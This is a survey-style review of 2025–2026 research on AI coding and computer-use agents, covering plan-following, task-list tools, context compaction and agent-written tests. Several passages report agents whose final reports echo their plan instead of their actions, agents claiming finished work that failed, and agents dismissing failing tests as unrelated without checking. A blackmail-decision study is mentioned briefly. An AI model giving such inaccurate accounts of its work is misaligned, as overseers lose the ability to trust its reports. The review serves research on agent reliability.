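How often agents plan unprompted depends on what counts as a plan. *RigorBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering discipline, reports that coding agents rarely write an explicit plan before coding unless something requires it. They can plan, because the quality of their planning rose sharply when a scaffold required a plan file before any edit. Average use per task also fell from about 42,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to about 37,400. If agents planned whenever it saved effort, they would presumably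 have done so without the requirement.

A looser definition gives a higher rate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own projects, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. They counted any statement of intended steps, such as "I'll read the config, then update the handler", and found a plan in 2,646 of the 5,475 sessions in which the agent took any action. For a planned sequence P and the logged actions L, they measured divergence as

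Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that occurs in both P and L in the same order, not necessarily without gaps. Divergence averaged 0.36, and on average the agents never carried out 28% of the steps they had stated. The true figures could well be higher. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running, and compared plans of about six steps with logs of about 59 actions. Nearly any log that long contains a read, then a write, then a run, whether or not the agent had its plan in view.

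When an agent strayed further from its plan, the developer was no more likely to change its code afterward (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This could be because agents drop steps that have become unnecessary, or because the plan had little influence to begin with.

An agent's own report cannot establish whether it followed its plan. When agents kept to their plans, their final reports resembled what they had done, but the further they strayed, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with Lucy Suchman's argument from the 1980s that plans help people act but do not control what they do, and that much of the appearance of following a plan comes from how people describe their actions afterwards.

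In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three fairly small models (Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B) write a plan for each task and then act freely. A program checked whether the agents carried out every step in the stated order, allowing for other actions in between. Depending on the model, they did so in only 12% to 25% of trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites.

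Agents kept to long plans less often than short ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B kept to 22% of plans with four or five steps and 6% of plans with eight to ten. Some of this decline occurs because longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step on schedule would complete 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The check for whether agents followed their plans is also rough. On a sample of household tasks, it agreed only modestly with two human judges, who agreed no better with each other.

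Having a plan in the context window made little difference to success rates. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 solved 38% of tasks without a plan and 36% with one, while Qwen3.6-35B went from 18% to 22% and Gemma stayed at 13%. DeepSeek-V4 solved 44% when Oota and colleagues replaced the free-running agent with software that split each task into parts and gave them to the model in order. The software forced the model to follow the plan, but it also changed how the model worked in other ways, so the gain cannot be credited only to following the plan.

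Other experiments found larger effects. In *DCAS* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified with no planning step, 48.2% after writing its own plan and 49.2% with a plan from a much larger model in the same family. A plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger Anthropic model, raised the rate by about 15 points. The content of a plan can therefore matter a good deal, although a stronger model's plan may help mainly because it includes the diagnosis. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), removing planning from the scaffold made the small model Nemotron-3 30B fail earlier. The share of its failures that began with a failure to find the right file rose from 56% to 74%.

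Stronger models seem to depend less on the written plan. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), a study of agents that write code for graphics chips, dummy plans mainly hurt the weaker models, and the content of the plan made little difference to the strong ones. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), telling three of OpenAI's 2026 coding models (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) to plan before coding brought no consistent gain over telling them just to solve the task. If such a model still writes a plan, it may gain nothing from it on that task, as one would expect if it wrote plans out of habit. It may also have done the useful planning in its reasoning before it wrote the plan down.

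### When an agent chooses to plan

Reconsidering a plan is worthwhile only when there is enough reason to doubt it. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, turn this trade-off into a formula, in which the gain from a new plan is

A_plan(c) = E [ V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old) ]

where c is everything the agent has in its context, p_old is its existing plan, p_new is the plan it would write now, and V is the future reward it can expect while acting under a given plan. Against this they set C_plan, the sum of the tokens spent, the delay and a term for instability, because an agent that replans constantly keeps changing direction. The agent should write a new plan when A_plan is greater than C_plan.

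Paglieri and colleagues first tested a model with no special training, Llama-3.3-70B, in Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. They told it to plan at every step, every second step, every fourth and so on, or never. It did best at intermediate intervals in both settings. In the network search, planning at every step led to the most backtracking. When the researchers told models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or not at all. This looks like habit, although the models may just have been unable to judge when they needed a new plan.

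Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first on 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress in the game and an optional penalty for the tokens in each plan. According to a language model judge, reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed from 16% to 20%. It also raised the share that the agent appropriately dropped in response to changed circumstances, from 35% to 41%. The trained model slightly outscored the larger one while producing 85% fewer tokens.

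A higher penalty for planning led to fewer and shorter plans, and performance did not fall much. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to do some of its planning without writing it out. The drop in written plans fits planning as a subgoal, but it also fits planning as a habit, because the penalty was applied during training and punishment can weaken a habit. A better test would be to raise the penalty after training has finished, tell the agent, and see whether it plans less in the next game.

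When Paglieri and colleagues skipped the demonstrations and trained with reward alone, the agent that could write plans did worse than one that could not. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows how reward could in principle teach an agent to take steps that change only its internal state. Reward can strengthen such a step because it can improve the agent's next choice of action. In Crafter, though, the small model apparently had to see examples of useful plans before reward could reinforce them.

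The fully trained agent also followed plans that people wrote for it, more reliably than the untrained model or the one trained only on demonstrations. When a person supplied the plans, it collected diamonds, the game's final achievement, which no agent had managed alone. Different text led to different actions, so the plan was influencing what the agent did.

### Changing the text and watching the action

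Several experiments make smaller changes to what a model has written and then look at its next action. Most alter the reasoning just before the action rather than a plan from many rounds earlier. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in a grid world with a key and a locked door. They took the reasoning the model had written in one situation, pasted it into another where the model had made a different move, and had it choose again. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged with the pasted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the second situation.

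A second experiment added one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the move in about 10% of cases. So the text did influence the choice, but less when the model was confident. The model usually reached a stable choice about halfway through its reasoning, so it wrote much of the text after choosing. A plan could likewise describe a course of action that the model has already chosen.

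In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied what happens when written text goes out of date. Their agents moved files, some of them locked, while a background process switched locks on and off. The process announced only which file had changed, so the agent had to work out the file's current state from the history. When Qwen3-8B did not reason before each command, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with about 2% when it did.

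An agent's old notes helped it until they became wrong. In one test, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later announcement meant that it was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its notes were still in the context window, and in 10 of 75 when they were not. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21 cases. An outdated plan could mislead an agent in the same way. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a slightly different history, it acted on that reasoning even though it could also read the true history.

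Tests that use edits like these can underestimate the influence of text. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models deciding whether to commit blackmail in a fictional scenario. Inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts changed the decision little. Sentences the model produced itself, when asked to rewrite that part of its reasoning, changed it much more. A model may notice that an inserted sentence does not fit and correct for it. An agent that ignores a false step inserted into its plan might therefore still have followed a similar step it wrote itself.

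The closest evidence on plans written near the start of a long trajectory comes from *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026). Mehta and Datta asked agents in simulated household tasks for a plan, recorded what happened next, and replayed the same trajectory with the plan removed. Before each action, they measured the difference between the model's internal activity with the plan (h_A) and without it (h_B) as 1 − cos(h_A, h_B), which is 0 when the two patterns point in the same direction. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.45 before the first action after the plan and 0.11 before the second. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time, so it does not shrink quickly in every model.

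The agent may still be following the plan after the difference fades. Its thoughts after planning often repeat parts of the plan, and both versions included those thoughts, so by the second action the plan may have been influencing the agent through them. The two versions also differed in length, which can affect the measurement.

Mehta and Datta also tried deleting old text from the context window. Llama-3.1-70B completed 57% of runs with the full history, 22% when the scaffold kept only its basic instructions and the four latest messages, and 21% when it kept the plan as well. They had no results for individual tasks from which to estimate the margin of error, but these figures show no sign that the plan alone was enough to make up for the lost history. The deletions also removed the record of what the agent had seen and done, so it could not easily tell which steps of the plan were already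 complete.

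## Task lists, progress notes and checkpoints

A written plan moves further back in the context window with every round, and it does not show which steps the agent has completed. A task list can help with both problems because the agent returns to it and updates it while working. If agents use lists for this, a list should matter most on long jobs, where the scaffold cuts the early rounds before the agent has finished.

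### How a list tool works

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, both include a tool for keeping task lists. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent adds each item as pending, marks it as in progress when it starts the work and as completed when the work succeeds. It can also delete items it no longer needs.

In the calendar repair, the agent would first send the scaffold four pending items. It would set "reproduce the fault" to in progress before writing its test. Once the test had failed as expected, it would mark that item completed and set the next to in progress. According to dsebastien's notes, Claude Code stores the list on disk, so it survives when the scaffold shortens the conversation.

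According to *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex works in much the same way. The model calls a tool named update_plan, and Codex saves the steps with their statuses and shows them to the user. Later prompts refer back to the list, including the one Codex sends when it shortens the history.

The tool's design affects how often the model sees its own list. With TodoWrite, Claude Code's older tool, the model rewrites the whole list at every change, as Anthropic explains in a guide to the tools that replaced it. With the newer tools, the model adds or changes one item per call and sees the rest only by requesting it. Rewriting the whole list takes more tokens but puts the unfinished items back at the end of the context window, so it may work like the reminders that helped all four models in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

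Neither account of these tools mentions any check on the work itself. An item is complete when the agent marks it complete.

### Lists made on instruction

The code change that added the planning tool to Codex, *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, included the instruction "At the start of the task, call `update_plan` with an initial plan". The model was also instructed to call the tool again after each step and keep exactly one step in progress. A list that an agent makes under such instructions is weak evidence that it formed a subgoal of its own.

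The instructions also cover when to make and update a list, so an agent that skips the list on an easy job may be following a rule rather than weighing whether the list is worth the effort. The Codex prompt reproduced by Tech Dev Notes includes the rule "Do not use plans for simple or single-step queries". It also requires the model to update the list when its plan changes and to explain why. Anthropic's documentation likewise gives three or more distinct actions as a typical occasion for a list. A test that compares easy tasks with hard ones would partly measure how well these agents follow instructions.

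Some task lists are mainly for the person watching the agent. In *agent: Add update_plan tool*, the developers of the code editor Zed tell the model to use its list to show that it has understood the task and to make complicated work easier for the user to follow. An agent could keep such a list faithfully without using it in its own work.

### Taking the list away

In October 2025, an OpenAI developer turned on Codex's list tool, update_plan, by default (pakrym-oai, 2025, *Enable plan tool by default (#5384)*). On 14 August 2026, Claude Code stopped offering its list tools to Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models (Anthropic's changelog, 2026). OpenAI's developers switched update_plan off again by default on 31 August. Users of either product can turn the tools back on.

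Anthropic's explanation is that "Newer models track multi-step work without a written todo list". It advises developers to restore the tools only if their own software reads the list to log the agent's activity or display its progress. If this is right, the list no longer helps the newer models and is useful only to whoever is following the work. Anthropic's documentation gives no measurements to support this, but the company had reason to get it right, since it would have lost customers if results on long tasks had got worse.

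OpenAI's change had a different background, according to Vaughan. Developers had connected Codex to outside task trackers such as Jira, and the agent would update its own list, the tracker or both, until the two no longer matched. The agent also kept updating its list in automated runs where nobody was reading it. Those updates look like a habit, but the agent had instructions to make them, and the list could still have helped it after the scaffold shortened the history.

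Agents' behavior without the tool is more informative. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026) reports that the model still reasons about its tasks but no longer maintains a structured list. If so, the agent gets the same result in another way, as we would expect of an agent with a subgoal. However, this is only a general description of the product and doesn't measure how often the agent does this.

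A proper experiment would remove only the list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out the conditions for such a comparison: both groups have the same model, instructions, stopping rules and tasks, but only one has access to the tool. The switch in Codex that turns off update_plan does not meet these conditions because it also deletes the planning advice from six different prompts, so any change in success could come from the missing advice. No published study of either product seems to have isolated the list's effect.

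The nearest controlled result for coding agents concerns notes that people supply. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 288 runs by two agents on 17 real tasks, varying how the agents were given a project's background file. This made no measurable difference to whether the code was correct, and any effect was probably smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The notes did change how the agents worked. In one project, the file warned that the tests were expensive, and the agents were less likely to run the full set blindly. Failures were mostly due to the agents being unable to write the required code, which no background file could have fixed.

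### When the context window fills

In what developers call compaction, the scaffold replaces a long history with a summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can also request compaction with a command, and since October the program has prepared summaries of some very long conversations while they sit idle. After compaction, the model works from several kinds of saved material, only some of which it chose to create.

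| What remains | Who creates it | What the agent can recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | The model, when the scaffold or user requests it | Whatever findings and decisions the model included |
| The task list | The model, through the list tool | Which steps are finished and which are open |
| A progress note in a file | The model, on instruction or unprompted | Reasons, commands and rejected fixes |
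| Saved versions of the code | The scaffold, or the model if it uses version control | The code as it was before an edit |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code copies the affected files before the model changes them and saves the conversation so that the user can resume it or go back to an earlier point. These checkpoints are not evidence about the agent's goals, because the scaffold would make them for any model. Progress notes that the agent writes without being told to are better evidence, especially if it writes more of them as its context window fills.

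A summary is not always the best way to save space. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that hiding coding agents' old command output cut costs by about half and worked as well as having a model summarise it (cited in Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*). An agent can often rerun a command if it needs the output, but it can't recover its reasons for a decision as easily.

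### Summaries that share in the reward

Most models write these summaries because they are prompted to. The software company Cursor used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train its coding model to write them well. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one training attempt can consist of several stretches of work. Between stretches, the model summarises what it has done, then continues from the summary. The reward for the final result applies to every token the model wrote during the attempt, including the summaries.

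In simplified form, one attempt changes the model's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

(r − r̄) Σ ∇ log π(token)

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. Each term in the sum is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make one token more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. The average is 0.5, so training pushes every token in the successful attempts up with a weight of 0.5, and every token in the failed ones down with the same weight.

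If the model writes an excellent summary and then ruins the code, training makes both less likely. Over many attempts, though, the model succeeds more often after summaries that kept what it needed, so those become more likely. The Cursor Research Team found that the trained summaries consistently led to fewer errors than summaries requested by a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens. Its account does not give the size of the improvement.

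The content of these summaries is therefore tied to what happens afterwards, which imitation alone would not ensure. This does not show that the model now summarises for a reason. An experimenter could test that by telling the model that its full history will remain available after the summary. If the model writes summaries to preserve information, it should then write a shorter one, or none.

Cursor's training affected task lists more directly. Besides rewarding good code, it penalised behaviour that would annoy users, such as adding items to a to-do list and leaving them unfinished. A model can avoid that penalty by finishing the work or by making fewer lists.

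Another penalty covers effort in general:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and rounds that the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, which shrinks as x grows. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.5, an extra unit adds about 1 at the start of a task and a third of that after 80 units. Updating a list is a tool call, so it adds relatively more to the penalty in a short task than in a long one. A model trained this way could learn to keep lists only on long jobs without being told when a list is worthwhile.

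### Memory in computer-use agents

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have more to lose track of, because each screenshot takes up space and many important facts never appear on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work among three roles, normally all played by the same model. A manager keeps a record of requirements, outputs and facts, each marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager chooses one subtask from the record, an executor carries it out starting with an empty context window, and an auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything. The manager marks an item completed only if the auditor's evidence supports it, whatever the executor reports.

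The results for Alibaba's model Qwen 3.7-Plus were:

| Benchmark | Tasks fully completed without the system | With it | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (work that combines the screen and typed commands) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (typed commands only) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long desktop tasks) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |

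The WeaveBench comparison is the most convincing because both versions ran on Claude Code with the same model, and the difference was 33 of 114 tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, the gain was six of 108 tasks, and the comparison was less even because the lower score came from the benchmark's official results for an agent taking one action at a time, while Ma and colleagues' system could also type commands. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 7 tasks to 12 on a subset of 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

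None of these figures measures the effect of a list by itself, because the system combines a record with fresh context windows, an independent check and the chance to try again, and Ma and colleagues did not remove these one at a time. The token counts suggest that checking the record took more effort than keeping it. The manager, which maintains the record, used between 2% and 8% of the tokens, and the auditor used between 19% and 38%.

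In the system that Yu and colleagues built at Huawei, the scaffold keeps count for the model of the actions left in the budget, the edits in each window since the last save, and the times an identical action has failed. It suggests saving after six edits, advises a change of approach after three identical failures, and blocks the action after six failures. It repeats a briefing on the task before every call to the model and keeps only the last three screenshots. With Claude Opus 5, the system scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks, against 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model.

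Yu and colleagues then switched off the counts, warnings and repeated briefing together, on 93 tasks that involve several applications. The score fell by 6.6 percentage points when the agent could see only its latest screenshot and by 5.5 points when it could see all of them. Both versions also differed from the full system in how many screenshots the agent could see, so the loss cannot be attributed to the missing reminders alone. Each version ran only once. The agent ran out of actions on 2 tasks with the full system and on 3 or 7 without the reminders, depending on how many screenshots it could see.

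The result of this experiment concerns memory kept by the scaffold, not a list written by the agent. The same is true of *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), where removing an agent's accumulated task history cut its success from 63.3% to 50.0% on 30 desktop tasks. Both results show that computer-use agents benefit from knowing what they have already done, so an agent could benefit from keeping a list, at least where the scaffold does not already keep that record.

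The save reminder is more relevant to checkpoints. According to Yu and colleagues, a model that has to track its own progress sometimes finishes work without saving it. The need for a reminder suggests that the model does not reliably treat saving as a subgoal, though it may not have noticed that its work was unsaved.

### How lists and notes fail

The most obvious failure is when an agent reports that something is finished and it isn't. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to standardise a document's headings using the menus of LibreOffice, a word processor. Without their system, the agent edited the underlying file directly and stopped when the headings looked right. It scored zero because the task required the menus. With the system, it used the menus, the auditor confirmed all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89. This false report was about the whole task rather than one item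 on a list, but an agent that ticks off its own items relies on the same judgment.

OpenAI's prompts suggest that Codex sometimes updated its task lists late. The instructions in *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)* forbid the model from moving an item straight from pending to completed, or ticking off several items together afterwards. They also allow it to mark every step completed if it did everything in a single pass, in which case the list recorded the work but didn't guide it.

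An agent can also keep repeating a step after detecting that it is failing. In another of Ma and colleagues' cases, the agent detected that a window in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, was not responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. When the manager's record included the failed step and the evidence still missing, later executors looked for that evidence instead, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

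Notes can lead an agent to follow rules that nobody gave it. Yu and colleagues have a separate agent prepare the briefing from a library of advice on each application, and they warn that a quoted rule tends to lose the condition that limits when it applies. For example, "do not edit the image with other programs" may apply only to tasks that have to be done in the image editor, but an agent that reads the rule without that condition will follow it on every task. Their scaffold therefore replaces each quotation with the full paragraph it came from.

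A list might also grow beyond what the user asked for, or an agent might mistake its own old note for an order from the user. Neither happens in the four pairs of trajectories that Ma and colleagues describe in detail. The original Codex instructions forbid the model to list merging its own pull requests (adding its proposed changes to the main code), but the stated reason is that it cannot merge them.

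### Whether a list carries the goal

In the systems described here, the scaffold stores the goal, while the agent uses the list to track its progress. Codex stores the user's goal separately from the list, and Vaughan notes that the agent can pursue the goal across sessions with the list switched off. Ma and colleagues give the original task to all three roles in every round. Yu and colleagues keep it in a message that the scaffold never shortens. When an agent in such a system stays on one job for hours, it does so partly because the software keeps showing it the task. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would keep pursuing a goal without that help.

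A task list can still give an agent a subgoal. One of Ma and colleagues' tasks required screenshots of a faulty spreadsheet before and after its repair. The agent working alone began the repair before it had taken all the "before" screenshots. In the version with a manager, the manager's record listed those screenshots as pending, and the next executor took them before editing the spreadsheet, although it had no memory of previous rounds. The executor had also received the original task, but the record determined which part it did first.

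In an ordinary session, the task list and the history contain much the same information, so an agent could ignore the list without doing worse. An experimenter could test whether the agent relies on the list by running the same tasks with and without it, both in a context window that holds the whole history and in one so small that the scaffold has to cut the history. Removing the list should make little difference in either window if it only records progress, but should do much more harm in the small window if the agent relies on it.

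The experimenter could also falsify the list right after a cut by ticking an item that the agent has not done. In the calendar repair, that item might be the search for the same mistake elsewhere. If the agent skips the search, it is relying on the list, perhaps too much. If it looks at the code, finds the second faulty comparison and reopens the item, it is treating the list as a means of getting the calendar right.

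## Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent can tick off an item on its task list without doing the work. A test is harder to satisfy, because the code has to run and the result can show that the agent was wrong. But the agent still chooses what to test and what counts as the right answer, so its test can contain the same mistake as its code.

### Reproducing, inspecting and checking

An agent can use its own tests to reproduce a bug, check a fix and inspect the values a program produces. In the calendar repair, the agent's test reproduced the bug by failing before the edit and checked the fix by passing afterwards. If the agent had not known the cause, it could have printed the week number of each date, seen 53 followed by 1, and worked back to the faulty comparison.

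The agent has to know the right answer to reproduce a bug or check a fix. Programmers usually write that answer into the test as an assertion, a statement that stops the program with an error unless a condition is met, such as the second date being 4 January. To inspect the code, the agent only has to print a value and read it.

The three jobs stop being useful at different points. An agent that has found the cause gains nothing from more inspection but may still need to check its edit. Writing its own check adds little if the project's existing tests already cover the bug. An agent that writes tests for a reason should write or skip them accordingly.

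### Six models and the same 500 bugs

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted all 500 tasks using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. A program searched these trajectories for new Python files whose names marked them as tests, such as names beginning with "test".

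| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Test files per task, where there were any | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 3.5 | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 1.6 | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 3.6 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 5.2 | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 3.7 | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never created a test file and solved nearly as many bugs as Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can do well on this benchmark without creating test files. The three models that created test files most often solved the fewest bugs, but the models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that the files did harm.

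If agents write tests because a bug is hard, they should write more of them on hard bugs. Bugs that a model failed to solve are a rough stand-in for hard ones, and no model was clearly more likely to create a test file on these than on the bugs it solved. Kimi K2 Thinking created one on 97.8% of its unsolved bugs and 97.5% of its solved ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 79.7% and 84.9%. But when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files, it wrote an average of 4.2 on unsolved bugs and 3.3 on solved ones. Across the six models, agents that had written test files ran them 6.5 times per unsolved bug and 4.8 times per solved one. The extra testing may be a response to difficulty, but an agent that routinely tests after every edit would also test more on a bug that takes more edits.

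In test files from the five models that wrote enough of them to compare, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that printed information from the running program and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. Depending on the model, 70% to 78% of the prints showed an actual result or intermediate value. The rest showed errors, success messages or summaries such as the length of a list. Over half of the assertions checked for one exact value.

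The agents therefore seem to have used their test files largely to inspect output. Counting print statements probably overstates this, because an agent that prints the next date and reads "4 January" has checked its fix about as well as it would have with an assertion.

### Asking for tests and forbidding them

The other 2,000 trajectories came from an experiment in which four models attempted the same 500 tasks again with new instructions. Chen and colleagues told the two models that had written relatively few test files to write at least one per task, and told the two that had written many not to create any new test files or scripts.

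| Model and instruction | Tasks on which it started or stopped writing test files, as told | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | 9% more |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | 4% fewer (could be chance) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | 49% fewer |
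| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | 33% fewer |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 bugs that it had missed before and missed 27 that it had solved. Each model attempted each task only once under each prompt, so some of these differences would probably have occurred even if the prompt had stayed the same.

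Kimi K2 Thinking had been writing test files on nearly every task. When it mostly stopped, it read half as many tokens and did about as well. The tests may have been a habit, but the experiment leaves several other explanations open.

The program that searched the trajectories recognised only files named as tests. It did not count a short check typed into the command line, a script called "reproduce.py", or a run of the project's existing tests, so GPT-5.2 may have tested its work on far more than 2.4% of tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking may have replaced the test files it was forbidden to write with quick checks on the command line, as an agent would if it wanted the information those files had provided. But any replacements must have taken less effort, because the model also made 35% fewer calls.

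Some of the test files in the original runs were probably a response to the scaffold's standard prompt, which includes the advice "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust". All six models received this advice, so it cannot explain why GPT-5.2 wrote so few test files and MiniMax M2 so many. For the two models told not to write tests, Chen and colleagues removed the advice as well as adding the ban, so the results reflect both changes.

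The intervals also include real losses, down to 32 fewer bugs solved out of 500 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Suppose that in one task out of 30, an agent's own test catches a mistake the agent can repair. Without tests, it would then solve about 17 fewer bugs out of 500, and neither of the two experiments that banned tests was large enough to rule that out. Across both experiments, the models failed to solve 113 bugs they had solved before and solved 91 they had not. If all the tasks are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

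On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner stopped writing test files, it failed to fix 49 bugs it had fixed before and fixed 28 it had previously missed, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. But this group excludes the tasks on which the model had written no tests in the first round, and it had done worse on those. Some of its first-round fixes in the remaining group were probably lucky and would tend not to recur in a second round, even if the model had kept writing tests.

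A test can be worth writing even if it leaves the score unchanged. Checking a correct fix never changes the result, but the agent cannot know beforehand that the fix is correct. Inspection can also confirm a diagnosis that the agent would have acted on anyway. Whether such tests justify using twice as many tokens depends on whether the agent has any reason to save tokens.

The study's best evidence of habit is how often the models ignored the ban. Kimi K2 Thinking still created test files on 151 of the 500 tasks, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner on 73. The models could have checked their edits by running the same few lines from the command line, without creating a file. The instruction may also have had less effect as newer text accumulated after it, which Liu and colleagues suspected happens with written plans. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* also reports "excessive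 self-verification" in a coding model that the company had given more reinforcement learning.

### What a passing test is worth

An agent can use a test to check its code only if it learns something from the result. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' own test runs revealed. They gave ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features to build in two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and extended its own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

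The agent's last test run passed in 74% of stages, and 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The rate for all stages was 50.4%, so a passing run was very little evidence that the new behaviour worked. When the last run failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 5 points in a fairer comparison, which matched stages of the same task that some agents ended with a passing run and others with a failing one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, the gap without matching was half a point.

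Agents often work until their tests pass, so both good and bad code may end up passing. A test may still have been useful earlier by exposing mistakes that the agent then fixed, but the final result is weak evidence of whether it did.

Better-aimed tests are not enough either. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code, tested every stated requirement and finished with a passing test, but its code still failed the hidden tests. In over half of these stages, the agent had written faulty logic or misread the specification. In 34 of 60 sampled stages, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. An agent that misreads a requirement can write the same misreading into both the code and the test. If the calendar agent had believed that the event should skip the first week of January, its test would have confirmed the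 wrong dates.

The agents rarely acted on a failure that remained at the end of a stage. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, they said that the failure was unrelated to their work or already existed. They had checked this in only 23 of those stages by running the same test on the original code. These figures exclude every failure that an agent repaired before the stage ended, so they don't establish that the agents were uninterested in test results. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing run passed the hidden tests.

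Other papers also show that a passing test run is weak evidence that the code is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test run in 893 attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B. The code at that point was correct 72% of the time if the agent had run the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, and 60% of the time if it had run only a script of its own. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that 59% of failed submissions by ten models came after a test run in which the agent saw no failures. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in engineering simulation programs.

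Some of these disagreements may come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, for example because the hidden tests check for details that the task description doesn't include. An agent that passes its own test but fails the hidden tests on such a task may have done what the user asked.

### One sentence in the prompt

Datacurve, which makes training data for coding models, has reported that a single sentence can largely stop strong models from testing their work. Its DeepSWE benchmark, which is unrelated to the agent DeepSWE-Preview, has 113 original tasks from 91 projects, and its agents also run on mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI. The tasks neither ask for tests nor discourage them. VentureBeat reported that in over 80% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each created tests with the project's testing framework and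 ran them. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 28% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 18%.

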